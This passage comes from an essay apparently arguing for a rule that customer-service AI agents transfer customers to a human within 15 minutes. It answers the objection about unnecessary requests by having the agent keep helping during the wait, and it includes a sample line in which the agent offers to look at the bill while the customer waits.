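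The hardest objection to answer is that people will ask for a human when the AI agent could have helped them sooner. Kagan and colleagues found that people sometimes avoid a chatbot even when it would save them time, and every unnecessary request lengthens the queue. Doctorow's reply that customers will freely choose chatbots if the chatbots are any good is therefore too optimistic.

But this is a reason to offer help during the wait, not to delay the transfer. The 15 minutes start when the customer asks for a human, and the act doesn't stop an agent from helping in the meantime. It might say, "I'm connecting you now, and it should take about ten minutes. I can look at the bill while you wait, if you like." The customer keeps their place in the queue and can leave it if the agent solves the problem.
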